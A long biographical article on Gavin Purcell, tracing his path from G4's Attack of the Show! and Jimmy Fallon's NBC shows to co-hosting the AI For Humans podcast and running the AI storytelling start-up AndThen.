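# Gavin Purcell: from television producer to co-host of AI For Humans

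## Producing for television and the web, 2002 to 2020

Gavin Purcell is an American television producer and writer who co-hosts *AI For Humans*, a weekly comic podcast and YouTube show about artificial intelligence. He launched it in April 2023 with Kevin Pereira, a former cable television host. In their listing for the show, they say it aims to catch listeners up on AI news, tools and issues. Much of that news concerns generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code from a request. In *Gavin Purcell*, a short biography for the start-up program a16z speedrun, he introduces himself as chief executive of AndThen, which makes spoken games and stories with AI characters, and as a former showrunner of *The Tonight Show Starring Jimmy Fallon*. He was showrunner, the producer who runs a television series day to day, for about a year. He spent much longer as a producer and writer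 on Fallon's two NBC shows, where part of his work was getting pieces of a nightly broadcast to spread online.

### G4 and *Attack of the Show!*

Purcell had not planned to work in television. According to the notes for a 2015 interview with the podcast Story In A Bottle, he grew up in Seattle, taught English in Korea and failed to get into graduate school before he found work in Hollywood as a production assistant. One of his tasks was cleaning the office refrigerator. In Digiday's *My Big Break*, he recalled cleaning it so thoroughly that the executive producer gave a shout-out to whoever had done it.

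By the early 2000s he was a producer at G4, a new cable channel about video games, where he met Pereira, then an intern. The cable operator Comcast started G4, with Charles Hirschhorn, a former president of Disney's television division, as founder and chief executive. Before the launch, Next TV's *Comcast Net To Play In Video Game Arena* reported that Comcast expected to spend roughly $150 million on the channel over four years. A second cable company, Insight Communications, had a share in G4 by the time it went on air on April 24, 2002. Fast Company Middle East's *‘AI for Humans’ may be the most entertaining way to learn*, the best-known profile of Purcell and Pereira, wrongly says that NBCUniversal created the channel in 2002. NBCUniversal did not exist until 2004, and the mistake probably arose because it came under Comcast's control in 2011.

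G4 opened with 13 original series, including a highlights show for multiplayer matches and a tips show for players stuck on a level. Next TV's *G4 Aims Originals at Video Game Fans* reported that its two owners had promised it 3 million homes, but it needed about 30 million to turn a profit. In May 2004 G4 bought TechTV, a channel about computers, for $300 million. On March 28, 2005, it replaced TechTV's best-known program, *The Screen Savers*, a daily show heavy on practical information, with *Attack of the Show!*, keeping the hosts Kevin Rose, Sarah Lane and Pereira. In *G4 Hits Reset Button*, Umstead quoted the channel's head of programming promising a more irreverent look at technology. By then G4 had 50 million subscribers, and the new show led into its evening schedule.

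*Attack of the Show!* ran live for an hour, five days a week. The hosts covered the latest news in games and technology, then moved on to films, animation and other topics fans were debating. *Publishers Weekly*, the book-trade magazine, profiled the show early in its run for its coverage of comics. The comedian Blair Butler reviewed new titles in a regular segment, "Fresh Ink". Jeff Smith, who created the comic *Bone*, visited the studio. The show also followed Pereira around the floor of the San Diego Comic-Con for four days in a row.

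Purcell, then supervising producer, told the magazine that he wanted to broaden the show from technology to pop culture. He reasoned that the staff, who were between 22 and 35 and had come of age in the 1980s, were much like the audience and could therefore air whatever they liked themselves. "It's a media show for people like us," he said. At morning meetings he encouraged the segment producers, who each prepared one item of the hour, to pitch comics artists as guests, provided the artists could cope with live television.

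Purcell told Digiday that he was the show's executive producer, presumably after a promotion, and a trade report from 2008 gives him the same title. Later descriptions have inflated it. Lazar (2025), introducing Purcell as a guest on the podcast *The AI Download*, calls him "co-creator and showrunner" in the episode notes. But Purcell did not claim to have created the show when he described the job to Digiday, and Umstead's report of the launch credits no creator.

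### *Late Night*, cut into pieces

In May 2008 NBC announced that Jimmy Fallon, a former *Saturday Night Live* performer, would take over its 12:30 a.m. talk show, *Late Night*, from Conan O'Brien. Purcell learned that Fallon was a fan of *Attack of the Show!* when Fallon's manager called to suggest a meeting. Purcell told Digiday that the manager did not mention *Late Night*, but he had heard that Fallon was getting the show and wrote a list of things it should do differently. Later the same day he was told that Lorne Michaels, the creator of *Saturday Night Live* and executive producer of *Late Night*, wanted to see him in New York. Purcell thought of that meeting mostly as a "vibe check". Few of the people who started the show had made that kind of talk show before. Fallon and the producer Mike Shoemaker came from sketch comedy, and Purcell came from a hybrid of talk and technology. Purcell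 considered their inexperience an advantage.

Michaels already believed that the show had to be on the web, because teenagers came home from school and turned on the computer before the television. So Fallon began posting nightly video blogs three months before the first broadcast. A reviewer for Tubefilter, a trade site for online video, was hopeful about Purcell's involvement but unimpressed by the first installment, a minute and a half of Fallon chatting to the camera. The reviewer had wanted the team to use the blog to try out routines and let early viewers shape the show, but saw a behind-the-scenes promotion instead.

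Purcell's plans were closer to what the reviewer wanted. On the day of the premiere, March 2, 2009, Nieman Lab's *What Jimmy Fallon — yes, Jimmy Fallon — can teach newspapers* (2009) reported what he had told the journalist Nicholas Carlson. The writers would test ideas on the show's website, "a kind of farm team for the show". Producers would also hand each guest a small video camera backstage after the interview and put the lightly edited footage online. Purcell wanted geekier guests too. "Steve Jobs is a celebrity to us," he said, applying the *Attack of the Show!* principle to a broadcast network's audience instead of G4's.

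Some of this reached the air within weeks. *‘Late Night’ host Jimmy Fallon embraces technology* (Milian, 2009) described a running gag in which the show made up Facebook status updates for members of the studio audience. Before interviewing Cameron Diaz, Fallon asked his Twitter followers, who numbered about 300,000, to help compile the questions. Kevin Rose, the former *Attack of the Show!* host, and his partner from a web-only series appeared as guests, as Robert De Niro had. The show featured so many gadgets that people wondered whether manufacturers were paying. Purcell told Milian that they were not, and that the show would be clear about sponsorship when it came. He added that "products can be content", and Fallon planned to demonstrate advertisers' goods on air because viewers with digital recorders were skipping the commercials.

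The clip was the part that lasted. A late-night hour already consists of separable parts (a monologue, a sketch, an interview, a song), and *Late Night* designed some of them to make sense on their own. In one such segment, in July 2009, while Fallon was campaigning to reunite the cast of the high-school sitcom *Saved by the Bell*, its star Mark-Paul Gosselaar gave an entire interview in character as Zack Morris. Later that year, Purcell told Mediaite for *Jimmy Fallon and Late Night* that it was the show's biggest viral success so far. A second clip, of Fallon impersonating Neil Young and singing the theme from *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*, spread more slowly. Purcell found this fascinating to watch because some viewers at first didn't know what they were seeing.

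Purcell picked one segment each night and put it on the website while the show was still on the air, so viewers could start sharing it overnight instead of the next morning. He told Mediaite that the team made segments "thinking about how they will live off the TV show," but did not sit down to plan a viral hit. He gave some of the credit to G4, where people could try things because nobody was looking very closely.

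Years later, Digiday asked Purcell for the secret to the show's viral clips. He credited surprise and working hard to make good things, whatever their length. He added, almost as an aside, that the show had to fill five hours a week, all of it already in segments, so a lot of clips went viral partly because there were a lot of clips. That is surely part of the explanation, since even five usable segments an hour give a weeknight show 25 chances a week. But volume can't explain why Fallon did better online than his competitors, who also filled an hour most weeknights. That leaves surprise and quality, which are hard to separate from success after the fact, or factors Purcell didn't mention, such as Fallon's musical impressions and NBC's own distribution.

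### From *Late Night* to *Tonight*

Purcell moved with Fallon to the earlier and more prominent *Tonight Show* in 2014. By then the two had set up a company to build websites and apps around the program. In *Social Computing Symposium 2016*, a talk at Microsoft Research, Purcell (2016) described the show's 24-hour cycle on social media and how the staff cut up each broadcast for different platforms.

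The show's clips drew a large online audience but at first earned NBC little. In 2015 NBCUniversal's chief executive, Steve Burke, told investors that 70 percent of *Tonight Show* viewing happened through clips on digital platforms, and that the company was earning nothing from it. NBC had spent several years gathering Fallon's clips onto its own YouTube channel, and agreed only in 2015 to sell advertising there jointly with YouTube, according to *Late Shifting* (Frankel, 2018), a feature in the Television Academy's magazine. The research firm OpenSlate estimated the channel's ad revenue that year at $500,000 to $600,000 a month, the most in late night. YouTube kept 45 percent, which would have left NBC with roughly $300,000 a month. By 2018 the channel had 15.8 million subscribers, compared with 11.3 million for Jimmy Kimmel's and 4 million for Stephen Colbert's.

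Purcell was early to online video and good at it, but he worked in a large organization that was also pursuing it. Gutelle, in *The Guy Who Helped Make Jimmy Fallon A Hit*, gave him a big role in the channel's growth and wrote that most similar programs had followed Fallon's lead. Frankel starts earlier, with a *Saturday Night Live* short that drew more than 2 million views on the newly launched YouTube in December 2005, and describes an NBC digital team of about 200 people, some of whom worked inside the Fallon production.

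His awards record points to the same specialty. The Television Academy's *Gavin Purcell* lists 13 Emmy nominations and two wins, both for interactive media. He won in 2010 for "The Jimmy Fallon Digital Experience", the website of *Late Night*, and in 2015 for the *Tonight Show*'s use of social media. His eight nominations for a series or special and his two for writing did not win.

| Program | Series or special | Writing | Interactive media |
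| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Late Night with Jimmy Fallon* | 2011, 2012, 2014 | 2011 | 2010 (won), 2011 |
| *The Tonight Show Starring Jimmy Fallon* | 2014, 2015, 2016 | 2014 | 2015 (won) |
| *I Love You, America* | 2018, 2019 | none | none |

Purcell has won two Emmys, which speaker biographies tend to describe as "a number of Emmys". For his work on Fallon's shows in those years, the Television Academy credits him as producer, supervising producer and writer, but never as executive producer, the title that Lazar's notes give him for *Late Night*.

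### Vox Media, Hulu and a year as showrunner

Purcell stopped working with Fallon in the fall of 2016 and returned three years later. Fast Company's profile describes him as working with Fallon continuously from 2008 until late 2020, and other accounts of his career often make the same mistake.

Vox Media, the online publisher, hired Purcell in October 2016 as its first head of video. MediaPost's *Purcell Heads Video For Vox Media* reports that he would start on November 1 and oversee video for all eight of the company's brands, including the news site Vox.com, the technology site The Verge and the restaurant site Eater. Purcell said that he hoped to bring over "some of the lessons of TV", such as how to work with major talent and how to develop new people on both sides of the camera. In his job with Fallon at NBC, he had adapted television for the web, whereas Vox already had a web audience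 and its chief executive, Jim Bankoff, wanted formats that might later suit television.

Purcell was soon making television himself again, as showrunner and an executive producer of Hulu's *I Love You, America*. It was the first program in this record that he ran outright. In the variety and talk series, the liberal comedian Sarah Silverman went to meet people unlike her. She traded embarrassing stories with firefighters in Mineola, Texas, and went on a blind date with a conservative lobbyist in Washington. The series ran for 21 episodes. Hulu canceled it in January 2019, as Jewish Journal reported in *Hulu Axes Silverman’s ‘I Love You America’* (2019). The Academy nominated it for best variety sketch series in 2018 and again in 2019, after the cancellation.

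Later in 2019 Purcell signed an exclusive deal to produce scripted and unscripted programs for Universal Television, NBC's sister studio. An executive there praised his "talent for bridging genres and platforms". TheWrap's *‘I Love You, America’ Showrunner Inks Overall Deal with Universal Television* credited both of his Emmys to the *Tonight Show*, but he won the first four years before Fallon became its host.

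NBC called Purcell back soon after the deal began. Jim Bell, who had produced the network's *Today* show and its Olympics coverage, had agreed to run the *Tonight Show* for one year and chose not to extend. On November 4, 2019, NBC announced that Purcell would take over as interim showrunner. Fallon was trailing Colbert in the ratings, and Colbert had become late night's leading commentator on the Trump administration. NBC's stated response was to emphasize the web, with an appointment that "leans into the show's digital and social strengths", as quoted in Next TV's *Gavin Purcell Named Interim ‘Tonight Show’ Showrunner*. The Los Angeles Times, in *Jim Bell is stepping down as executive producer of NBC’s ‘Tonight’* (2019), wrote that Purcell had previously spent five years at the program. His first stint was closer to two and a half years, or about seven and a half counting *Late Night*.

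Four months into Purcell's job, the pandemic closed the studios. Fallon had to make the show from home, and Purcell's task became keeping it on the air. That summer he led the return to Studio 6A at Rockefeller Center. In the fall of 2020, shortly before the presidential election, NBC replaced him with Jamie Granet-Bederman, who had worked with Fallon since 2009. TheWrap's *Gavin Purcell Exits as ‘Tonight Show’ Showrunner, Jamie Granet-Bederman Will Replace Him* reported that a former head writer, Nedaa Sweiss, would help her as co-showrunner until the end of the year.

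Purcell had only planned to hold the post temporarily, according to TheWrap's *‘Tonight Show’ Head Writer Rebecca Drysdale Exits With Vow*, published the same week. There is no sign that NBC pushed him out. Colbert still led in the ratings when Purcell left, as Malone noted in *Granet-Bederman Named ‘Tonight Show’ Showrunner*, but Fallon had spent part of that year broadcasting from his house, which makes it a poor test of any digital strategy. Purcell returned to his development deal at Universal Television.

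## How AI For Humans began, 2020 to 2024

Purcell's career is hardest to follow between his departure from the *Tonight Show* in late 2020 and the spring of 2023. The best account is the guest biography for his and Pereira's later interview with Kevin Rose, their former colleague at G4. According to Podbean's *Gavin Purcell & Kevin Pereira, The Future of AI (#55)*, Purcell has founded "multiple companies in the emerging tech space", working with AI and with Web3, a loose name for internet services built on the blockchains behind cryptocurrencies. The biography has no company names or dates, so some of these ventures may be older, like the one he set up with Fallon to build websites and apps. Purcell distinguishes AI from Web3. His interview with the education group aiEDU partly covered how AI differs fundamentally from crypto, blockchain and the metaverse, according to the episode notes.

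Pereira began performing online at 14, hosting an internet audio show full of prank calls. He worked as a network administrator at an internet service provider before joining G4 in 2002, and he stayed with *Attack of the Show!* until 2012, four years after Purcell left for *Late Night*. He then hosted a syndicated quiz show, *Let's Ask America*, and truTV's *Hack My Life*. *Kevin Pereira*, his Banff World Media Festival speaker biography, lists credits in editing, music composition and sound design, as well as shows his production companies have made for Disney, Amazon and Nintendo, among others. More recently he has led AI product work at Telly, which makes television sets. When G4 relaunched in 2021, Pereira returned to host a new *Attack of the Show!* He left in September 2022, ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

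### A guessing game, then a show

Purcell and Pereira had stayed friends, but according to Fast Company Middle East they only began working together again around the time generative AI reached the general public. Pereira had played with cruder AI programs for years, but he described the arrival of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a sudden change. Lawyers and writers were worried about their industries, he said, and "nobody could tell if a photo was real."

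Pereira and Purcell's first project was a visual guessing game in the spirit of Wordle, the daily word puzzle. They used AI to produce tens of thousands of pictures and hundreds of thousands of questions, more questions than two people could have written by hand in the time they had. Within five months of ChatGPT's release, they had built the game, tested a prototype and moved on, because they found they would much rather talk about what else AI might do.

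Meanwhile, friends and relatives kept asking Purcell and Pereira to explain what was going on, and a week later there would be something new to explain. Purcell told Fast Company Middle East that noticing this was "a real aha moment". Much of the material was so technical that sending someone a link wouldn't help. He and Pereira already knew how to make a show, so they decided to make one.

The first episode came out on April 13, 2023. Pereira and Purcell called it "Episode Zero" in their notes and described it as their first recorded conversation about AI. They discussed what to name the show, the week's news, and how close humanity was to its end. They also introduced Gash, an "uncensored" talking chatbot without the usual restrictions on what it can say, and later demonstrated the software behind it. A week later they introduced Mr. Yeast, a bread-obsessed, devoted fan of the YouTube star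 MrBeast, and then explained how to make a similar character at home.

### How an episode works

Each of the first ten episodes ran for about an hour, with news, new tools and usually a longer stunt. The hosts soon added a regular segment, "The Dumb Thing We Did With AI This Week".

The July 6, 2023 episode is fairly typical. In the news, Pereira and Purcell discussed OpenAI's account of its world tour, Arnold Schwarzenegger's remarks about AI, and how far AI was to blame for Twitter's recent troubles. For his dumb thing, Purcell used the image generator Midjourney's new feature for extending a picture sideways to add more dogs to a poker game. Pereira had an AI agent plan his week, which worked. The main stunt was a fantasy novel about Hot Dog City, written with GPT-Author, and Gash read a passage from it. In their notes, Pereira and Purcell gave the novel some credit for its alliteration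 but thought it was still far from human authorship.

Silly subjects like these were useful for judging AI tools. Purcell had already tried to build Seattle out of hot dogs with Adobe's image generator, and he tested another by having it draw the television chef Guy Fieri as SpongeBob, which is called "the Fieri Test" in the notes. Listeners don't need technical knowledge to judge whether a picture looks like Guy Fieri, and the hosts can repeat a request months later to see how much the tools have improved. Pereira gave Fast Company Middle East the example of horses on roller skates. He said that a few months earlier, Midjourney might have produced something that looked "kind of like a horse on roller skates", but now it would draw a photorealistic herd of them.

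Pereira tended to use the programming tools. He wrote a computer game called "Demotivational Snake" with one and made stick-figure animations with another. Purcell more often made pictures and wrote comedy, such as muscular presidents, fast-food mascots as weary middle managers, and new lyrics about the podcast for the song "One Week".

The AI co-hosts were the show's most distinctive feature. A chatbot supplied their words, and the hosts used the voice generator ElevenLabs to speak them. Gash was an aggressive radio shock jock whom the hosts put in a series of situations in the first few months. In June 2023 they sent him on speed dates with Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Bard, and the next week to therapy with a "Dr. Claude". In July he interviewed another chatbot, Pi, as his possible replacement. The hosts then put him on "temporary, unpaid leave" and began trying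 out other co-hosts. According to Pereira and Purcell's notes, these included Eunice, a senior citizen who had been around since the early days of computing. In February 2024, just after Google retired the name Bard, the co-host was Bard, who discussed why the company had let him go.

Most of these characters said little that explained AI, and listeners learned more from hearing how the hosts had made them. One exception was Mrs. Thompson, a stern third-grade teacher who appeared in September 2023 to put a tweet by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, into plain language.

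The show was close to the industry it covered. By August 2023 it had a sponsor, Supermanage, which sold AI management software. The show's first human guest was a co-founder of Coqui, an AI voice company. In November the hosts interviewed a co-founder of the music generator Suno, and in their notes they called its product "incredible" and urged listeners to try it. Outside journalists were also guests, including Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal*. The hosts also told listeners when their demonstrations failed. After having ChatGPT write jokes as Shakespeare, Cleopatra and Napoleon, Pereira and Purcell reported that the results were "all pretty bad". In January 2024 Pereira tried an automated telephone agent and Purcell a video tool, and both trials "went horribly wrong".

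### Robocop versus the Terminator

Fast Company Middle East opened its profile with a stunt debate, broadcast on May 18, 2023, over whether Robocop or the Terminator would win a fight to the death. Pereira and Purcell used Bard to create an expert on Robocop's side and ChatGPT to create one for the Terminator, and had the chatbots make up the experts' names and backgrounds. Bard came up with Dr. Ehyaigh (pronounced "AI"), who had a doctorate in film studies from Berkeley, and ChatGPT came up with Dr. Cinebotik, who was educated at Cambridge.

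Dr. Ehyaigh argued that Robocop thinks, feels and adapts, while the Terminator only kills. Dr. Cinebotik replied that Robocop's feelings and doubts would lose him the fight. Dr. Ehyaigh then repeatedly cited Robocop's "versatility" without giving an example. Dr. Cinebotik compared this to expecting a refrigerator to win a marathon because it is good at keeping things cool. Joe Berkowitz, who wrote the profile, thought the metaphor clunky but gave Dr. Cinebotik the win for better-developed points.

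For someone who had never used a chatbot, the debate was a good demonstration of how little a confident argument proves. The hosts had assigned the sides, and with a small change to the prompts they could have had ChatGPT argue for Robocop, probably just as confidently. The doctorates were as easy to generate as the arguments, and an invented expert can sound equally authoritative on a medicine or an election. The following week, a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter, giving the hosts a real case of AI fakery to discuss.

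Listeners could also hear that chatbots often restate a claim in new words without adding anything to it. A reader may skim past the repetition, but it is much more obvious when an opponent is waiting to attack it.

The debate was a poor comparison of the two products, however. Pereira and Purcell gave each chatbot a different character and a different side, and Bard may have had the harder case. Chatbots also vary their answers to the same prompt, so a second round could have gone the other way. A fair test would have meant swapping the sides and repeating the debate many times, which would have been tedious to listen to. The subject also hid the most serious problem with chatbots at the time, their tendency to make up facts, because made-up facts hardly matter in an argument about two fictional cyborgs.

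The hosts used the format again in July 2023, when they had ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2 debate cats versus dogs. A year later, according to Pereira and Purcell's notes, they spent 14 minutes on an AI debate about whether AI was good or bad.

### The audience

The earliest audience figures are from early 2024, when Fast Company Middle East reported that the show was up 300 percent since November but had not yet reached the top 20 technology podcasts on iTunes. The audience had therefore quadrupled in a few months, but without a starting number, its size is unclear. Some of the new listeners may have come from other podcasts. In December 2023, for example, Carly Reilly, whose show had previously covered Web3, shared a conversation she had recorded for *AI For Humans* with her own audience, according to TuneIn's listing for *The Carly P Reilly Show*.

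The hosts' biggest early success was a TikTok clip praising OpenAI's video generator Sora, posted on February 15, 2024, the day OpenAI unveiled it. The clip drew two million views, though much of that interest must have been in Sora. Four months later, Pereira and Purcell celebrated reaching 10,000 subscribers, presumably on YouTube, or one for every 200 views of the clip. Purcell had seen a similar gap at NBC, where Fallon's clips at first drew a huge online audience but very little money. By July 2024, he and Pereira had added other sources of income for their own show, advertising themselves as speakers and asking listeners for support through Patreon, where fans pay creators directly.

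In October 2024 the show had a perfect score on Apple Podcasts from 196 ratings. This suggests loyal fans more than a large audience, especially since the hosts regularly begged for reviews ("WE NEED VALIDATION," they wrote that May).

By fall 2024 the show was shorter and focused more on news. Pereira and Purcell had worried at the start that they would run out of things to talk about, but soon they could barely keep up with the news. The first ten episodes averaged 68 minutes, while the six from September 5 to October 10, 2024 averaged under 45. The hosts' notes for those six episodes mention an AI co-host only once. The notes were mostly about news, with less about elaborate characters. The show's subtitle later changed from "Making Artificial Intelligence Fun & Practical" to "Weekly AI News, Tools & Trends".

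The most recent figures are for episodes rather than listeners. By May 2026, Pereira and Purcell had released 168 episodes, about 150 hours of audio, according to their listing in a podcast directory. Twenty-seven of them had come out since the start of that year, which is more than one a week. The hosts were still promoting the show with the headline of the Fast Company profile, which said that *AI For Humans* "may be" the most entertaining way to learn about artificial intelligence. Theyquoted it correctly in 2024, but their description of the show from the spring of 2026 leaves out "may be".

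## An AI company, AI films and industry talks, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 Purcell began running AndThen, an AI company he founded with Pereira and Rex Sorgatz, a programmer who had started companies before. Purcell is chief executive and Pereira is "Chief of Whimsy". According to a16z Speedrun's *AndThen*, the company has five employees in Los Angeles and belongs to cohort 005 of Speedrun, the start-up program of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz.

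### AndThen

Purcell and Pereira had been making AI characters for the podcast since 2023. AndThen's characters talk to the audience, while listeners could only hear Gash, one of the podcast's characters, talk to somebody else.

A human writer invents each experience's scenario and the characters' backstories, sets the rules and gives the player a goal. The player speaks out loud to one or more characters, and an AI model generates their replies in real time. The replies depend on what the player says, so each run is different. The company's software includes what it calls "narrative guardrails" to keep the conversation coherent. In *How AI Actors Illustrate The Need For Human Creative Input*, a September 2025 issue of his newsletter, Purcell promised that the writers would get bylines, as they would on an article, and could use their own voices.

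An early beta opened on October 1, 2025. AI For Humans' *Two Big AI Drops* (2025) announced it with a handful of experiences, including a daily game show called *Say Less!* In a launch note on Product Hunt, a site where developers share new products, Purcell wrote that the beta had five experiences and that he planned to add a few every week. He also wrote that the team had built tools for others to make their own and hoped to release them soon. An early player replied that the games were fun and natural, but "can't stop Larry from blowing up". Preventing this is presumably the goal of one of the games.

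The business plan depends on those tools. The founders describe their vision as "AI Audio Roblox", after the platform where users build games and publish them for one another. They want people to come back daily, and five employees can't write enough to keep a large audience busy. Purcell's insistence on human writers sets AndThen apart from automated content, but it also makes new experiences slower to produce. Opening the platform to outsiders would solve that problem if enough of them could write well for it.

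AndThen was still listed as a company in late November 2026, when Purcell's a16z speedrun biography named him as chief executive and gave its staff as five. He promotes it less than he used to. It came up in one newsletter after another in the fall of 2025, but the podcast's notes for late May 2026, collected by the directory CastFox, direct listeners to the newsletter, the Patreon page and a website for booking the hosts as speakers, and not to AndThen.

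### The newsletter and other projects

According to the directory Reletter, Purcell's free newsletter had reached 103 issues by June 2026, about two years' worth at one a week. It usually comes out on a Monday and takes about ten minutes to read. Purcell opens with an essay, interrupts it for a sponsor's message, and follows it with three short news items and something he likes, often a new tool or video.

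Purcell regularly covers Hollywood, as well as AI takeoff, jobs and the investment bubble. AI For Humans' *Archive* for December 2025 lists essays on the director James Cameron's contradictory statements about AI and on Disney's deal with OpenAI. Purcell called the deal the first major agreement between Hollywood and a top generative AI company. Just before Christmas, he offered advice on discussing AI with relatives who might hate it.

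He has also made some things without Pereira. In May 2026 he presented a solo episode on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical about AI, and three days later he introduced The Fishbowl, a "small AI experiment" with its own website. That week's newsletter advertised an "AI Focus Group", which may be the same project.

On November 2, 2026, AI For Humans' *Is This The "AI Bubble" Finally Popping?* (2026) announced a documentary about what AI is doing to children's education. Purcell had discussed how to prepare students for AI in his earlier interview with aiEDU, and in May 2026 he wrote that schools needed "an entire overhaul" of how they grade and teach. In the same piece he disagreed with the journalist Chris Hayes, who argues that AI will weaken people's ability to think. Purcell thought it depends on whether they use AI to skip thinking or to extend it, and called that "a you problem, not an AI problem."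 That is reasonable to tell adults, but it is much less help for a 12-year-old with homework due, which is presumably why schools would need the overhaul.

### The chicken trailer

Purcell's best-documented film experiment is a trailer for a horror movie about chickens that fight back. He made it in February 2026 with Seedance 2.0, a video generator from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. He tried the model before its general release and called it "an existential threat to Hollywood" in his February 11 newsletter. Within two weeks, ByteDance had delayed the release because of an outcry over the model's ability to reproduce celebrities and copyrighted characters.

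Purcell described the process in AI For Humans on February 23. He wrote about 12 prompts, most of them as basic as "chickens attack a Starbucks", and the model turned them into clips. He then trimmed the parts that looked most obviously artificial, put the clips in order and edited them to music. All of this took about 90 minutes.

Purcell offered the trailer as an example of what someone with his "limited skills" could do, then conceded that a lifetime of creative work had given him a shorthand. The steps he did by hand are the ones a television producer practices for years. In September 2025 he had written that he had not yet seen any AI tool edit well.

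A trailer also tolerates inconsistency unusually well because it consists of short shots held together by music. Viewers don't much mind if the chickens look different from one shot to the next. A feature needs its characters to stay recognizable for an hour and a half, and the failed attempts add up. In May 2026 Purcell and Pereira discussed an AI feature by the company Higgsfield that had just premiered at Cannes. It cost $500,000, including $400,000 for computing. This is very cheap for a feature film, but the project was still far larger than something one person could make in a weekend.

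### Advice to Hollywood

Purcell nevertheless expects the breakthrough to come from very small teams. He spoke at the 2025 summit of Realscreen, a trade publication for unscripted television. Later that year, he and Lazar discussed the rise of micro-studios, very small production teams that use AI tools to do work that once needed a large crew.

He made the case more fully in AI For Humans in May 2026, after an AI video about pigeons by Markos Slavnic won over many people who normally dislike such work. Purcell's friend Ben Relles had asked when there would be an AI series that everyone watched without minding that it was AI. Purcell replied that it was coming, and that someone like Slavnic, with a clever idea and a few hours to spare, would make it, not a major studio.

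One popular clip is weak evidence for this. A series has to be good every week, and at NBC Purcell had a nightly broadcast and a large staff supporting his viral hits. Big companies are also pursuing AI productions, and later that month Amazon's studio approved three generative AI projects. But Purcell may well be right about where the ideas will come from, since a person working alone can try a strange idea without persuading anyone to fund it.

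### What counts as slop

AI slop is a dismissive name for careless, low-quality AI-made content, and Purcell has argued at length about what it covers. In AI For Humans' *The Hard Truth*, from September 2025, he defined it as content that is made automatically, and often distributed automatically, with little or no human input beyond the first prompt. His example was a company that advertised podcast episodes made for $1 each. He listened to some and found them "VERY bad".

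Purcell did not count a video of a baby's adventures on an airplane, which had 196 million views. He hadn't made it and wasn't sure how its creator had, but he thought a person must have sifted through the clips and edited them together. He also thought people looking for someone to blame for such videos should consider who was watching them.

By February 2026 he was putting it differently, writing in AI For Humans that slop was about the intention and creativity behind the work, not the tool. He was criticizing a poor AI montage made for the Winter Olympics. In May he criticized the NFL's Arizona Cardinals for announcing their schedule with a three-minute Zoom call between mascots, most of them AI-generated. The post had fewer than 1,200 likes, while the Los Angeles Chargers' video, made without AI, had 100,000. "It was bad because it was bad," Purcell wrote in AI For Humans. He thought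 the Cardinals had shown fans that they couldn't be bothered to film the other mascots, for an idea that didn't need AI.

These are three tests (how much a human did, what the human intended, and whether the result is any good), and a work can pass one and fail another. People at the Cardinals clearly planned and edited their video, so it would probably pass the first test, yet Purcell wrote that it had failed "the AI Slop Test". Intention is hard for a viewer to see. In practice he seems to judge by whether the finished work looks as though somebody cared about it, roughly as a television producer would.

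Purcell then claimed that the public is "anti-bad" and doesn't really object to AI video. The pigeon example supports this claim. But he acknowledged in the same essay that AI was doing worse and worse in polls, and rival teams evidently thought it helped to boast that humans had made their videos. He also cited commercials that viewers hadn't realized were AI-assisted, but their lack of complaint is weak evidence of how they would react if they knew. A better test would be to show people the same video with and without an AI label.

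### What artists object to

In September 2025 the production company Particle Six said that an agency would soon represent Tilly Norwood, its AI-generated "actress", and many people were furious. Purcell sympathized with actors, who already struggled to make a living before they had to compete with software. He suggested that the reaction might have been milder if a real young actress had been the face of the project, and pointed out that Pixar's beloved characters are computer-generated too. But he acknowledged that generative AI differs because of the "underlying training problem", meaning that the models are trained on other people's work.

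A human face doesn't solve that problem, because a byline on an AndThen story shows the player who thought of it, but not whose writing or voices the model learned from, or whether anyone paid them. Purcell's emphasis on human authorship works best as an answer to a separate complaint from the actor and writer Seth Rogen, that AI-generated content is creatively bankrupt.

Performers and rights holders have had some success in setting limits. When OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, it was full of recognizable characters, but the company restricted their use within days. Purcell reported in AI For Humans that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had had early access, which he thought was probably a big reason users could rarely generate known actors. The talent agency WME had opted out all its clients. Purcell enjoyed the app, particularly the feature that let friends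 put one another in videos, which he thought might help it succeed as a social network. He also said he felt strange about some of what he saw there. By the end of March 2026, he and Pereira were discussing OpenAI's decision to discontinue Sora.

Purcell is most uneasy about AI in his own trade. In February 2026 he commented on a *New York Times* report about Coral Hart, a romance novelist who had used AI to go from around ten books a year to more than 200. He was happy to use AI for structure but felt "the words should come from me." He wondered whether writers who worked like Hart would crowd out those who refused, and he expected some books to be sold as written only by humans.

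He holds prose to a stricter standard than pictures, since he had no such qualms about letting Seedance generate every shot of his trailer. AndThen falls in between. A human writes the premise, but the model supplies most of the words the player hears, because no writer could prepare a reply to everything a player might say.

### Sponsors, talks and a start-up

Purcell earns money in several ways from the industry he covers. The newsletter's sponsors have included HubSpot, which sells marketing software, and Wispr Flow, an AI dictation tool. HP and Intel have sponsored the podcast to promote a computer. CastFox estimates from chart positions that each episode reaches between 38,000 and 139,000 listeners, a range so wide that it is only a rough guide. Fans can also pay through Patreon, and companies can book Purcell and Pereira for events.

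Readers can easily spot the advertising. Sponsored issues have "In partnership with" at the top, and a line asking readers to support the sponsors comes just before the sponsor's message. The podcast's notes include a thank-you to HP and Intel.

Purcell has been just as open about owning AndThen when he promotes it. He called it "our new start-up" and told readers in October 2025 that he was in San Francisco to present it to investors. Two weeks earlier, he had ended a news item about the safety of Waymo's self-driving cars by telling the company that AndThen was made for it ("CALL ME"). His essay on AI actors was partly a sales pitch, and he said so in the opening lines. In it, he argued that AI creations need a human face, then introduced a product that has one.

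The disclosure is weaker when AndThen doesn't come up. Purcell's essay on the Cardinals made much the same case for human creativity without mentioning that he runs a company built on it. A new reader also wouldn't know that Andreessen Horowitz, which invests heavily in AI, has backed him. There is no sign that this changed what he wrote, and he held similar views before the company launched. Still, he could easily add a standing disclosure at the foot of each issue.

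The advertising also sometimes fits poorly with his advice. The sponsor's message in the Cardinals essay offered readers of any technical background a HubSpot guide to more than 200 ways to make money with AI, including content creation. A few paragraphs later, Purcell urged readers not to use AI to skip the work of having an idea.

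## What Purcell says about AI progress, jobs and risk

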